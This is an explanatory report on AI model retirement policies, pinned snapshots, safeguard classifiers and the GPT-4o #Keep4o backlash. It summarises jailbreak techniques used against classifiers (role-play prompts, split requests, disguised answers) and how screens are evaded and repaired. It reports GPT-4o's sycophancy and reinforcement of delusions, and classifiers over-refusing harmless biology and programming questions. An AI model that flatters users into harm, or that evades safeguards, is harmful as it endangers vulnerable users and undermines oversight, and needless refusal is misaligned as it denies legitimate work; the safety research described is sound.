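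Pinning a dated model version doesn't freeze everything, but it protects a developer much better than using a name that OpenAI can point at updated versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 under such a name twice, two months apart. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test.

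### OpenAI's notice periods

As of November 2026, OpenAI promised the following minimum notice before a shutdown:

- six months for generally available models;
- three months for specialised variants, such as models tuned for chat or programming, and for models that generate images;
- much less for preview models, with two weeks as its example.

All three have an exception if "safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". OpenAI would then give as much notice as it reasonably could, according to an August 2026 version of its *Deprecations*.

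OpenAI writes these rules itself and can revise them. The August version did not list image models in the three-month notice group. On 10 November, OpenAI gave users of gpt-image-2 exactly three months' notice, and by 18 November the rules included image models in that group.

### Six months for GPT-5 and three for GPT-4o

The table compares five snapshots, using the date in each name as the start of its life.

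| Snapshot | Notice given | Shutdown | Notice | Approximate life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months | 16 months |
| GPT-5.1, 13 November 2025 | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 6 months | 17 months |
| GPT-4.1, 14 April 2025 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months | 21 months |
| GPT-4o, 20 November 2024 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months | 26 months |
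| GPT-4o, 6 August 2024 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months | 29 months |

OpenAI followed its policy to the day for GPT-5. It gave notice of the shutdown ten months after release, so a company that took four months to build and test a product on GPT-5 had about six months before it had to start planning a move to another model.

OpenAI also kept changing the replacement it recommended for GPT-5, from GPT-5.5 at first to GPT-5.6 Sol by August and GPT-6.1 Sol by November. Developers who began testing as soon as the notice arrived may have finished after OpenAI stopped recommending the model they were testing. The developer who asked about gpt-5-mini was worried about cost, because the replacement suggested at the time was more expensive and their company used gpt-5-mini to classify very large numbers of items.

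GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are generally available models, so OpenAI's policy promised six months' notice. Their users got 92 days, including Christmas and New Year. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that OpenAI's entry gives no reason. OpenAI could have relied on its exception for safety or compliance, but it has not publicly done so. Some developers have complained that the notice breaks the policy, and others have asked OpenAI to keep GPT-4.1 until another model behaves the same way.

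The replacement for these models, GPT-6 Luna, costs less per token. But according to Digital Matters, it reasons before answering unless a developer changes the setting, which can make answers slower and more expensive and can break older plugins. Many small websites use such plugins, and their owners may not know which model is behind a chatbot that somebody set up in 2024. OpenAI emails customers who are actively using a model, but the email helps only if it reaches the person who can change the setting.

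OpenAI's announcements have not always been clear either. Its April 2026 email, reproduced in the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, at first included a model that OpenAI did not intend to retire. It also gave a new shutdown date for a version that had already stopped working. Developers on the thread compiled their own list of names and dates, partly because OpenAI sometimes listed an alias without the snapshot it pointed to.

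### Fine-tuned models and paid exceptions

Some customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. OpenAI keeps the fine-tuned version on its servers and shuts it down with the model it came from.

According to a developer on the April thread, OpenAI's earlier documentation exempted fine-tuned versions when the company shut down several GPT-3.5 snapshots in September 2024. These versions lasted about two more years, until the October 2026 shutdown that Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) describes. Another developer on the thread objected that many customers had spent a lot of time adapting these models to their needs.

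Customers can't simply repeat that work on a newer OpenAI model, because the company is closing its self-service fine-tuning platform. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026 and set 6 January 2027 as the last day for existing ones. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) reports that OpenAI then brought that date forward to 15 December. Customers keep their training examples and can use them with another provider or an open-weight model, but they lose the model they paid to train.

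A few customers may be able to keep using an old version after its public shutdown if they arrange "dedicated capacity" with OpenAI's sales team. This is computing power reserved for them, on which the model continues to run. Shutdown therefore means that OpenAI stops accepting requests for the model through the standard API, not that it deletes the model.

### Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic's policy in 2025 was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models, a third of OpenAI's notice period for general models. Anthropic's models can still last about as long as OpenAI's. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and, according to Digital Matters, will retire it on 22 January 2027, after about 14 months.

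Google is shutting down three preview text-to-speech models on 18 December 2026 and doubling the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1 January. Pinning a model version does not fix its price, so a provider can push customers off the version by raising the price, without shutting it down.

Microsoft promises a minimum lifetime, not only a notice period. Under the policy it published for Azure in April 2026, a generally available version stays available for at least 12 months. After that, new customers can't use it, but existing customers can continue for another six months. This resembles Apple's signing window, except that Microsoft also ends existing use.

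Azure sometimes moves customers to a newer version automatically. Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates* records that Microsoft began upgrading standard GPT-4o deployments on 9 March 2026 and retired the old version for them on 31 March. Microsoft set the retirement date for other deployment types at 1 October.

A request to a retired OpenAI snapshot fails, so the developer learns that something has changed. An automatic upgrade keeps the customer's software running, but its answers may change, as in the 2023 tests, and nobody may notice for some time. A failed request is probably better for software that makes important decisions, while an automatic upgrade is probably better for a chatbot whose owner has forgotten about it.

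The dates also show that a model may remain available after one host retires it. Microsoft retired standard deployments of GPT-4o more than nine months before OpenAI's shutdown date, and customers who still wanted the model could get it from OpenAI. The model also stayed in the API after OpenAI withdrew it from the ChatGPT app in February 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced at the time that the withdrawal brought no immediate change for developers.

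### Why shutdown needs no fuse

OpenAI needs no fuse or signature to stop API customers from keeping an old model version or going back to it. Customers can save a snapshot's name, their account password and every answer the model has given, but none of these can produce a new answer. Apple, by contrast, needed signatures, chip numbers and nonces because an iPhone owner could save both the old software and Apple's permission to install it.

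A shutdown would not affect a stolen copy of the model's parameters. Shutdowns burden customers, because software built on a retired model stops working on the date the provider chose, while a Switch owner who refuses an update can still play the games they have.

### What retirement does for safety

If a provider hosts ten versions, someone who wants harmful answers can try all ten and use the one that refuses least often. Adding a safer version does not help against this person unless the provider also removes the less safe ones or puts filters around them.

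Chen and colleagues made what is still the clearest comparison of old and new snapshots. They took 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer and wrapped each in a well-known jailbreak, a story that asks the model to play an amoral chatbot. GPT-4's March 2023 snapshot answered 78% of them, and its June snapshot answered 31%. Retiring the March snapshot would have removed a version that was much easier to jailbreak this way.

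GPT-3.5 barely improved, from 100% to 96%, and without the jailbreak the newer version answered more of the questions than the older one. A later date in a model's name therefore doesn't guarantee that the model is safer. The test used only one jailbreak, the most popular on a public website. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to recognise that prompt, in which case the figures overstate how much better it resisted others. Results from 2023 are a poor guide to how 2026 models compare.

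OpenAI kept the weaker GPT-4 snapshot available until 26 March 2026, 33 months after the June 2023 version came out. It cited declining usage when it announced the shutdown. The delay is hard to explain if resistance to model jailbreaks determines when OpenAI retires a version.

OpenAI introduces its list of shutdowns by mentioning the launch of "safer and more capable models", but the specific reasons it gives are commercial or practical. In April 2026 it said it wanted to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model. A developer replied on the forum that removing models people depend on reduces reliability. OpenAI probably also wants to use the computers that run old models for newer ones. Its offer of dedicated capacity fits this explanation, because OpenAI would have little reason to sell continued access to an old version it considered dangerous.

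At least one OpenAI employee, Ted Sanders, has argued for keeping old models (Willison, 2025). Discussing whether OpenAI would retire o3-mini after releasing o4-mini, he said that the newer model was much better but that any new model would do worse on some prompts, especially those that developers had adapted to the old one. He said OpenAI did not want to make people switch "every few months whether they want to or not". OpenAI shut down both models on 23 October 2026, when o3-mini was almost 21 months old.

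OpenAI did not give misuse as the reason in any of its shutdown notices from 2025 and 2026, though it sometimes could have. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports that one critic, Terre, argued that GPT-4o was unsafe because it tended to flatter users and reinforce delusions. OpenAI nevertheless gave developers three months to stop using chatgpt-4o-latest, the normal period for a chat variant. In November 2026 it gave users of gpt-5.5-cyber-preview, a model for computer security work, 88 days' notice, although its policy would have allowed about two weeks.

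These long notice periods may do less harm than they would for firmware. A flaw in an old version of iOS can give an attacker full control of a phone, but a jailbroken GPT-3.5 can give far less help than a current model could. Someone planning a serious cyberattack would probably gain more from jailbreaking the newest model, which retiring old snapshots does not prevent.

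## Safeguard classifiers that change while the model stays fixed

A provider can often stop a jailbreak without shutting down any snapshot, because a hosted model runs behind other software that the provider can update at any time. The main part of this software is the safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers for misuse. Retraining a classifier is much quicker than building a new model, but it can change the results developers get from a snapshot they pinned for stability.

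### What a pinned snapshot freezes

A request to a hosted model can pass through four layers, and pinning freezes only one of them.

| Layer | What it does | Does pinning freeze it? |
|---|---|---|
| Input screen | Checks the request; may block it or send it to another model | No |
| Model | Writes the answer | Yes |
| Output screen | Checks the answer as the model writes it; may stop it partway | No |
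| Account monitoring | Looks for patterns across many requests; may lead to a warning or a ban | No |

In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises never to change the parameters behind a model's name, but says it may change the software that routes requests, the safety classifiers and the method of choosing each word. It tells developers who notice unexpected behaviour that such an update is the most likely cause.

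If a classifier detects an attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can also add instructions to the prompt instead of blocking the request. The pinned model then receives different text from what the developer sent.

Account-level enforcement works more slowly. OpenAI has graded requests by risk since it introduced GPT-5. A company whose requests repeatedly score high gets an error and a warning email. If those requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the company loses access to the model. Developers can label each user with an identifier, which lets OpenAI block one person instead of the whole company. OpenAI warns that its criteria may change with usage or when new models come out.

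### A March repair for a January model

Suppose Maya runs a chemistry tutoring website and pins a snapshot in January. In March a new model jailbreak spreads online, and it works on her snapshot. The provider responds in four steps:

1. It collects a few examples from its monitoring or from people who report them.
2. It uses another model to write many variations on them.
3. It retrains the input screen on these variations, mixed with harmless requests so that the screen doesn't learn to block everything similar.
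4. It puts the new screen in front of every model it hosts, including Maya's snapshot.

Within days the jailbreak no longer works on Maya's website. The snapshot's parameters haven't changed since January, and the jailbreak would still work on a private copy of them, but only the provider has one. Maya can't refuse the new screen the way an iPhone owner can refuse an update, and she can't go back to the old one. If the new screen is slightly too broad, some of her students' ordinary questions about acids will be refused, and she won't be able to tell why from the snapshot's name.

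Anthropic made a similar repair in 2026. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on its new model Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to exclude foreign nationals but could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* attributes the controls to a jailbreak of the model and reports that Anthropic trained a new filter to block such requests. Fable 5 returned on 1 July under the same name, but the new filter rejected harmless programming tasks more often.

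### From written rules to a trained screen

To build these screens, Anthropic starts with what it calls a constitution, a list in ordinary language of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. An example for chemical weapons in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) permits explanations of school chemistry and household chemicals, and forbids help with obtaining or purifying restricted chemicals.

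The researchers then turn the rules into training data. A model without safety training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software translates and rephrases these examples and combines them with known jailbreak techniques, and a language model generates further attacks. The researchers train the classifiers on this data and a large collection of ordinary, harmless text. They can cover a new danger by editing the rules and generating new examples instead of collecting real ones by hand.

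The first version used two classifiers. The input classifier read the whole request before the model answered. The output classifier re-estimated, after every token, the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and followed a simple rule:

**Stop at the first token *t* where *p*(harmful | tokens 1 to *t*) > threshold.**

This lets the provider show an answer as the model writes it and still cut it off before the dangerous part. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also more harmless answers.

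### The results of 2025

Sharma and colleagues tested two systems in different ways, and the best results don't all belong to the same one.

They tested the first, a prototype, by inviting 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a dangerous field. The test used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered a prize of up to $15,000. About 183 people actively took part, for an estimated total of 4,720 hours (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417).

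None of the 113 submitted reports included answers to all ten questions, even when the researchers accepted answers with half the detail an unprotected model would give. Many of the most successful participants exploited the scoring, for instance by producing very long answers that happened to contain the expected terms. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have offered it to customers.

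The second system was practical to use, but the researchers tested it only with automated attacks, and its rules covered only chemical weapons. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers. The classifiers raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more conversations in the sample of 5,000, and used 23.7% more compute. With the prototype's broader rules, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic.

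The researchers also replayed a sample of the participants' prompts with different layers switched on.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | About 16% |
| Model with safety training | About 14% |
| The same, with the input classifier | 2% |
| The same, with both classifiers | 0.5% |

The participants had written these prompts to get past a trained model, so the comparison probably understates how well training works against less determined people. But against skilled attackers, nearly all the protection came from the layers the provider can replace without changing the model. Anyone who runs a model's parameters on their own computers can leave those layers out.

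### The successor

Further testing exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could split a harmful request into pieces that looked harmless, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the request. The output classifier did not receive the request, so it missed the disguise. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes that such attacks also make the model less capable. On a test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and 49% under another.

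Anthropic's researchers first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the request and the answer together. This worked better but used 50% more compute. They then put a lighter classifier in front of it to examine every exchange and pass on only the suspicious ones.

In the final system, the first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers the model already computes while it writes. It costs almost nothing because it doesn't require a second model. When the probe finds an exchange suspicious, a separate classifier examines it too, and the system combines their scores:

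**final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.**

In a month of trials on real traffic, the probe forwarded about 550 of every 10,000 requests, and the system flagged five for refusal.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the earlier design | Serious flaws found | Flaws per 100,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 1.9 | 0.073% |
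| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

An attack counted as a serious flaw if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak.

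The later design clearly costs less, but whether it is more secure is less certain because the counts are so small. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have uncovered three or four serious flaws, so finding only one could partly be luck. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, although they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

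Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, which is a larger drop than the table shows. The first figure comes from the 2025 paper. In the newer study, the earlier design refused 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop about a third, and two of the intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The same summary mentions one universal jailbreak found in a bounty programme for the first generation. The 2025 paper reports none, so Anthropic may be counting a later contest.

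The probe also ties the screen more closely to the model, because it uses that particular model's internal activations. A provider that hosts ten snapshots would presumably have to train and maintain ten probes, while a single classifier that works only on text can protect all ten.

### Learning from a single attack

Somebody will probably find a way past any screen, so the provider also needs to repair it quickly. Outsiders had publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of their release. In response, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied in *Rapid Response* how much a few observed attacks can help improve a defence.

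The researchers chose six published attack strategies and gave the defence as little as one successful example of each. A language model then tried to write 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers used these imitations in five kinds of defence, which they tested on three models, including GPT-4o. The tests used new attacks from the same strategies and unseen variants, such as attacks that hid the request in a different code.

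Retraining the input screen worked best. With one example of each attack strategy, it cut the success rate of familiar attacks by 99.6% and of unseen variants by 93.6%. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. A filter that searched for telltale text patterns also stopped familiar attacks well, but its effectiveness dropped much more on the variants.

The imitations accounted for much of this success. When the researchers retrained the screen on the observed examples alone, an average of 12% of attacks across both tests succeeded, compared with 1.3% when they used the full set of imitations.

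These variants were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can revise an attack after seeing it fail. The experiment also assumed that the provider could recognise a successful attack afterwards, and it did not measure how long a company would take to notice one, retrain the screen and deploy it. Peng and colleagues consider the method most suitable when an attacker needs many exchanges to do damage, because the provider then has time to react. It is a poor choice as the only defence if a single answer could cause serious harm.

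### Legitimate work that the screens block

Providers can also retrain a classifier to loosen restrictions. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions, because the company judged that the model could substantially help someone trying to make a biological weapon. Anthropic sent blocked requests to a less capable model, a switch it calls a fallback.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the rules over several weeks with expert advice, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. People could ask Fable 5 about laboratory results or symptoms with far fewer interruptions. The classifier still blocked virology, toxicology and drug design, so the model remained unsuitable for professional biologists.

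Anthropic's figure shows how much a "fixed" model can change. *Model IDs and versioning* calls the effects of such updates minor, which may be true for most customers but not for someone who was using Fable 5 to study biology.

The same model can also behave differently depending on where a customer uses it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the company updated the biology classifier on its own services on 6 August, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms to follow. A cloud company may also add its own filter. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes one for images of child sexual abuse that is separate from Anthropic's filters.

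When the biology classifier blocks a request before the model has written anything, Anthropic still charges for it, to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards. Anthropic chose to charge for blocks by the classifiers with the fewest false alarms, but a student whose harmless question triggers one of them is also charged.

Safeguard classifiers also make models harder to evaluate. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that Anthropic's apps automatically passed flagged prompts to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic's programming tool recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to avoid crediting Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

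### Changes without a version number

Developers can pin a model by name but can rarely pin the safeguard classifiers around it. A partial exception is OpenAI's free moderation model, which developers can use to check text and images in their own products. OpenAI's *omni-moderation* lists both an alias, omni-moderation-latest, and a snapshot from September 2024. OpenAI says it plans to "continuously upgrade" the model behind the service and warns developers who have set their own thresholds that they may need to adjust them. OpenAI doesn't appear to offer dated versions of its own checks on customers.

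Microsoft's *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service* describes a default filter policy called DefaultV2, which added a filter for model jailbreaks. A customer can tell from the policy's name which filters are on, but not which version of each classifier is running.

*Updates to content filtering* (Donoher, 2025) describes using GPT-4 on Azure to convert incident reports into structured data. In July, about 60% of attempts with one report triggered the self-harm filter, probably because the report described injuries. A few weeks later the same prompt passed every time, although Donoher had changed neither the model nor the filter settings. A volunteer moderator replied that Microsoft publishes no log of changes to the classifiers and can adjust them without changing the API version. Donoher was glad the prompt now worked but worried that another "stealth" change could bring the problem back.

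Lee (2026), an LG Electronics employee, reported a similar experience in *Content Filter Severity Downgrade*. Harmless requests, including one for the latest technology news, had once triggered a block for severe violence, Lee wrote, but now passed with a low warning. Lee asked whether Microsoft had changed the classifier and whether customers could see a history of changes. Microsoft's staff closed the case after supplying filter settings that blocked sensitive prompts, but their public summary answered neither question. Either customer may have overlooked another cause, and without a log they could not rule one out.

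Providers have reason to keep some of this private, because a detailed log could help attackers work out what a classifier had just been updated to block, much as a firmware patch reveals the flaw it fixes. Publishing only a version number and date would reveal far less, and developers would still know when to repeat their tests.

### The routing of GPT-4o conversations

In September 2025 OpenAI began sending some ChatGPT messages to a different model from the one the user had chosen. Many of the affected users had chosen GPT-4o.

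OpenAI announced on 2 September that it would route conversations showing "acute distress" to other models. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a user's investigation published on 27 September, found that ChatGPT was silently passing messages to an undocumented model named gpt-5-chat-safety. The Decoder noted that the system now covered any sensitive or emotional topic, which is much broader than acute distress.

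Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied the next day in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. He said OpenAI was testing a system that could switch to GPT-5 or a reasoning model designed to handle such topics with extra care. The switch applied to one message at a time, and ChatGPT would say which model was active if the user asked.

Users objected to the switch and its secrecy. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that even paying customers could not turn it off and often could not tell when it happened. One complained of "silent overrides" and argued that adults should choose a model based on their own risk tolerance. In the forum thread *GPT 5 and 5 instant guardrails, censorships and re-routings*, a person who had relied on ChatGPT through severe distress considered the safety measure itself dangerous and wrote that ChatGPT now gave them the numbers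 of helplines they had already tried and found unkind.

OpenAI also had serious reasons to act, since critics blamed GPT-4o for reinforcing delusions. In another thread, *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, one participant answered a complaint by saying that many people could not steer GPT-4o safely and that its storytelling had encouraged dangerous beliefs in some of them. These accounts don't show how often the switch helped or harmed people, and it could plausibly do either to someone in distress.

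The case for telling people about the switch is much stronger, since a label doesn't prevent the safer model from answering. OpenAI's help text, quoted in the same thread, describes a "Used GPT-5" note that sometimes appears under a reply. Anthropic labelled the replacement answers in Fable 5 conversations and let users turn off automatic switching. With switching off, a blocked request pauses the conversation and the user still doesn't get Fable 5's answer, so offering the choice doesn't weaken the protection.

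OpenAI had in effect retired GPT-4o for the messages it rerouted. Subscribers could still select the model, but they could not make it answer when they talked about their feelings, and some of them valued it for those conversations.

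## The retirement of GPT-4o in ChatGPT and the users who resisted

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. The first time, before it began rerouting emotional messages in September 2025, it restored the model within days. The second withdrawal, in February 2026, was permanent. Users campaigned against both withdrawals under the hashtag #Keep4o, and researchers have analysed tens of thousands of their posts.

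### Removed, restored and retired

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days from its release in May 2024 (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models. It gave users no notice period (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). When people reopened an old GPT-4o conversation, GPT-5 answered.

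The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told users on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users had it back, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement. In late October he said paying adults would keep access, at least for now.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. The Wall Street Journal, in an article that To Vima republished, notes that this could still mean hundreds of thousands of people. Only customers paying at least $20 a month could use GPT-4o, and they had to pick it from a submenu for each new chat. A petition quoted in 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) objected to the figure for this reason, and added that ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically for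 months. The 0.1% counts only people who deliberately selected GPT-4o, so it probably understates how many preferred it.

### Nine days of posts

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines the first protest. Lai collected the 1,482 public English posts containing #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025, which came from 381 accounts. Two researchers read and labelled every post. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, 13% expressed dependence on it as a tool, and 6% expressed both.

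Some users wrote about a companion who existed only in GPT-4o. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one explained. Switching to another company's chatbot would not have brought Rui back. A second user, who had relied on GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business, called its removal without notice a huge blow.

The 13% overstates dependence at work. Only 55 posts, or 3.7%, got the label for productivity and automated tasks. Most of the others in this group seem to come from a label for feeling respected and understood, which has little to do with work. The 27% for attachment also depends on how the labels were grouped, since it appears to leave out a label for treating the model as more than a tool, which a third of all posts got. Attachment was clearly the more common theme, but the exact percentages mean little.

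Lai also asked whether people who complained about losing their choice were more likely to protest in the language of rights. For this part, software searched the posts for listed words and phrases. Of the posts that mentioned lost choice in any form, 27.7% used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the rest. The two groups did not clearly differ in their use of the language of grief and friendship. The table sorts the posts by how strongly they described the loss.

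| What the post says about choice | Posts | Language of rights | Language of grief or friendship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that the change was sudden | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| Users can no longer choose | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| OpenAI forced or imposed the change | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

The 51.6% represents 16 posts. The standard 95% confidence interval is about 35% to 68%, assuming the posts are independent. They may not be, because a few people could have written many of the 16. The ten most active accounts wrote 28.1% of the whole sample, and one person wrote 79 posts.

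The word lists weaken the result further. The software found only about one in ten of the posts in which human readers saw a complaint about lost choice, so most such posts ended up in the comparison group. The list for rights also included "choice" and "consent", which anyone complaining about a forced change is likely to use. Lai presents the link as an association, not as proof that force caused the protest.

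A sample like this is good evidence of how campaigners described their loss, but not of what share of users were attached to GPT-4o, because people who didn't mind the change had no reason to use a hashtag demanding the model's return.

### Other languages and a longer period

*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from the first 48 hours, found by searching for the model's name instead of the campaign's hashtag. Attachment appeared in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Naito attributes the gap to a greater emphasis on relationships in Japanese culture, but did not measure the posters' attitudes. More than 90% of the posts came from X, where people who discuss ChatGPT in Japanese may differ in other ways from those who discuss it in English. Nearly a third of the English posts, many of them jokes and memes, fitted none of Naito's categories.

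Wu's study is much larger. It covers 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026, written by 6,270 accounts. A language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted them. About 22,900 posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and some gave two:

- 37% cited trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship;
- 31% cited the way it talked or the quality of its answers;
- 29% cited users' rights and fair treatment;
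- 28% said that nothing else was an adequate replacement;
- 11% cited personalised help or a history of working together.

In 46% of the posts that made a demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility. Users asked for access to GPT-4o in 42% and for compensation in only about 1%. Wu has so far checked the sorting on just 200 posts, and only for the reasons. The human checker and the models agreed moderately well on those. The hashtag limits this study in the same way as Lai's. Nobody appears to have surveyed a representative sample of GPT-4o's users.

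### The case for retirement

GPT-4o was prone to sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. In April 2025 an update made this so extreme that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* explains why the company had not caught the problem earlier. OpenAI had told its testers to concentrate on tone and style. Some thought the model seemed slightly "off", but users rated it well in live comparisons, and OpenAI released the update.

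According to the Journal, the version OpenAI restored was still sycophantic. OpenAI had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained GPT-4o on their choices. People involved also credited the model with large increases in ChatGPT's daily users, so the training that made people like GPT-4o probably also contributed to the flattery.

Families began suing OpenAI in August 2025. 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう's *OpenAIがGPT-4oの迎合性への社内警告を無視して早期公開し自殺や妄想を招いたとして7件の訴訟を起こされた*, a Japanese record of corporate incidents, summarises seven lawsuits filed on 6 November on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. Shortly before the retirement, a California judge combined 13 lawsuits involving suicides, attempted suicides, mental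 breakdowns and at least one killing. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was improving how ChatGPT responds to distress.

Lawsuits against OpenAI have continued since the retirement, and Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the families, announced three more on 16 October 2026. Some recent cases do not concern flattery or attachment. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes one in which parents allege that ChatGPT planned their daughter's withdrawal from the medicine that controlled her seizures.

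These are allegations, and no court appears to have decided whether GPT-4o caused any of the deaths. The Human Line Project, a support group, told the Journal that most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions it had collected involved GPT-4o. That count is weak evidence that GPT-4o was more harmful than other models, because GPT-4o was the default in the most popular chatbot for over a year and would appear in most cases even if it were no worse. The April update and the training method are better evidence that it was more harmful.

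In its announcement, OpenAI gave low usage and improvements in newer models as its reasons, and did not mention safety. But people briefed on the decision told the Journal that OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that the company found it difficult to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm and preferred to move users to safer models. Altman had said publicly in October that the model was "causing some users harm that they really didn't want".

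Safety was therefore probably part of the decision, though the direct evidence comes from unnamed people. It can't have been an overriding concern, since OpenAI kept selling GPT-4o to developers, who could build companion apps with it.

### The users' case

Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt, helped him manage chronic pain and inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist, said her AI companion had made her more confident, and she feared that losing GPT-4o could lead some users to suicide. 量子位 cites a Forbes report that some autistic users relied on the model to sort out their feelings and express themselves.

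Accounts like these deserve the same caution as the lawsuits. They are credible evidence that the model mattered to particular people, but nobody knows how many people it helped or harmed, or how they would have fared with another model.

Users also complained that GPT-4o's successors were cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) disputes that the newer models were less empathetic, and treats the protest as grief over a broken attachment rather than a rational judgement about lost abilities. But users can have good reason to object even if the new model is equally empathetic, because someone who has spent a year learning to work or talk with one model has to start again with the next. Developers who had adapted their prompts to old snapshots had the same problem.

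In Wu's study, about 13% of the posts that made demands objected to the portrayal of GPT-4o's users as addicted or delusional. An OpenAI employee known as roon had added to the resentment in November 2025 by calling the model "insufficiently aligned" and hoping that it "dies soon". Gerber, a psychiatrist quoted by Fortune (2026), finds it unsurprising that people become attached to chatbots, since they also become attached to dogs, cars and houses.

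The objection to the stigma is fair, because attachment alone doesn't show that someone is ill or has lost touch with reality. But the objection doesn't settle whether GPT-4o was safe. A product can exploit an ordinary human tendency, and a model that agrees with whatever a lonely person says may be most dangerous to the users who value it most.

### Notice, new settings and the API

Naito recommends introducing a new model gradually, announcing clear dates and keeping the old one available for a short overlap. The six months of paid access after August 2025 served as an overlap, but posting in Wu's sample still peaked around the final retirement. The extra time evidently didn't lead the campaigners to accept losing the model, though it may have helped people who only needed to move their work.

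The final notice of two weeks was shorter than Altman's promise had suggested, and shorter than the three months that developers using the API got for the same model. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* shows that longer access was possible, because business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April in chatbots they had configured themselves.

OpenAI offered new personality settings as a substitute, which let users choose a style such as Friendly and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. The company said that feedback about GPT-4o had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but it removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, four months after its release. Users who had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.1 had to switch models again.

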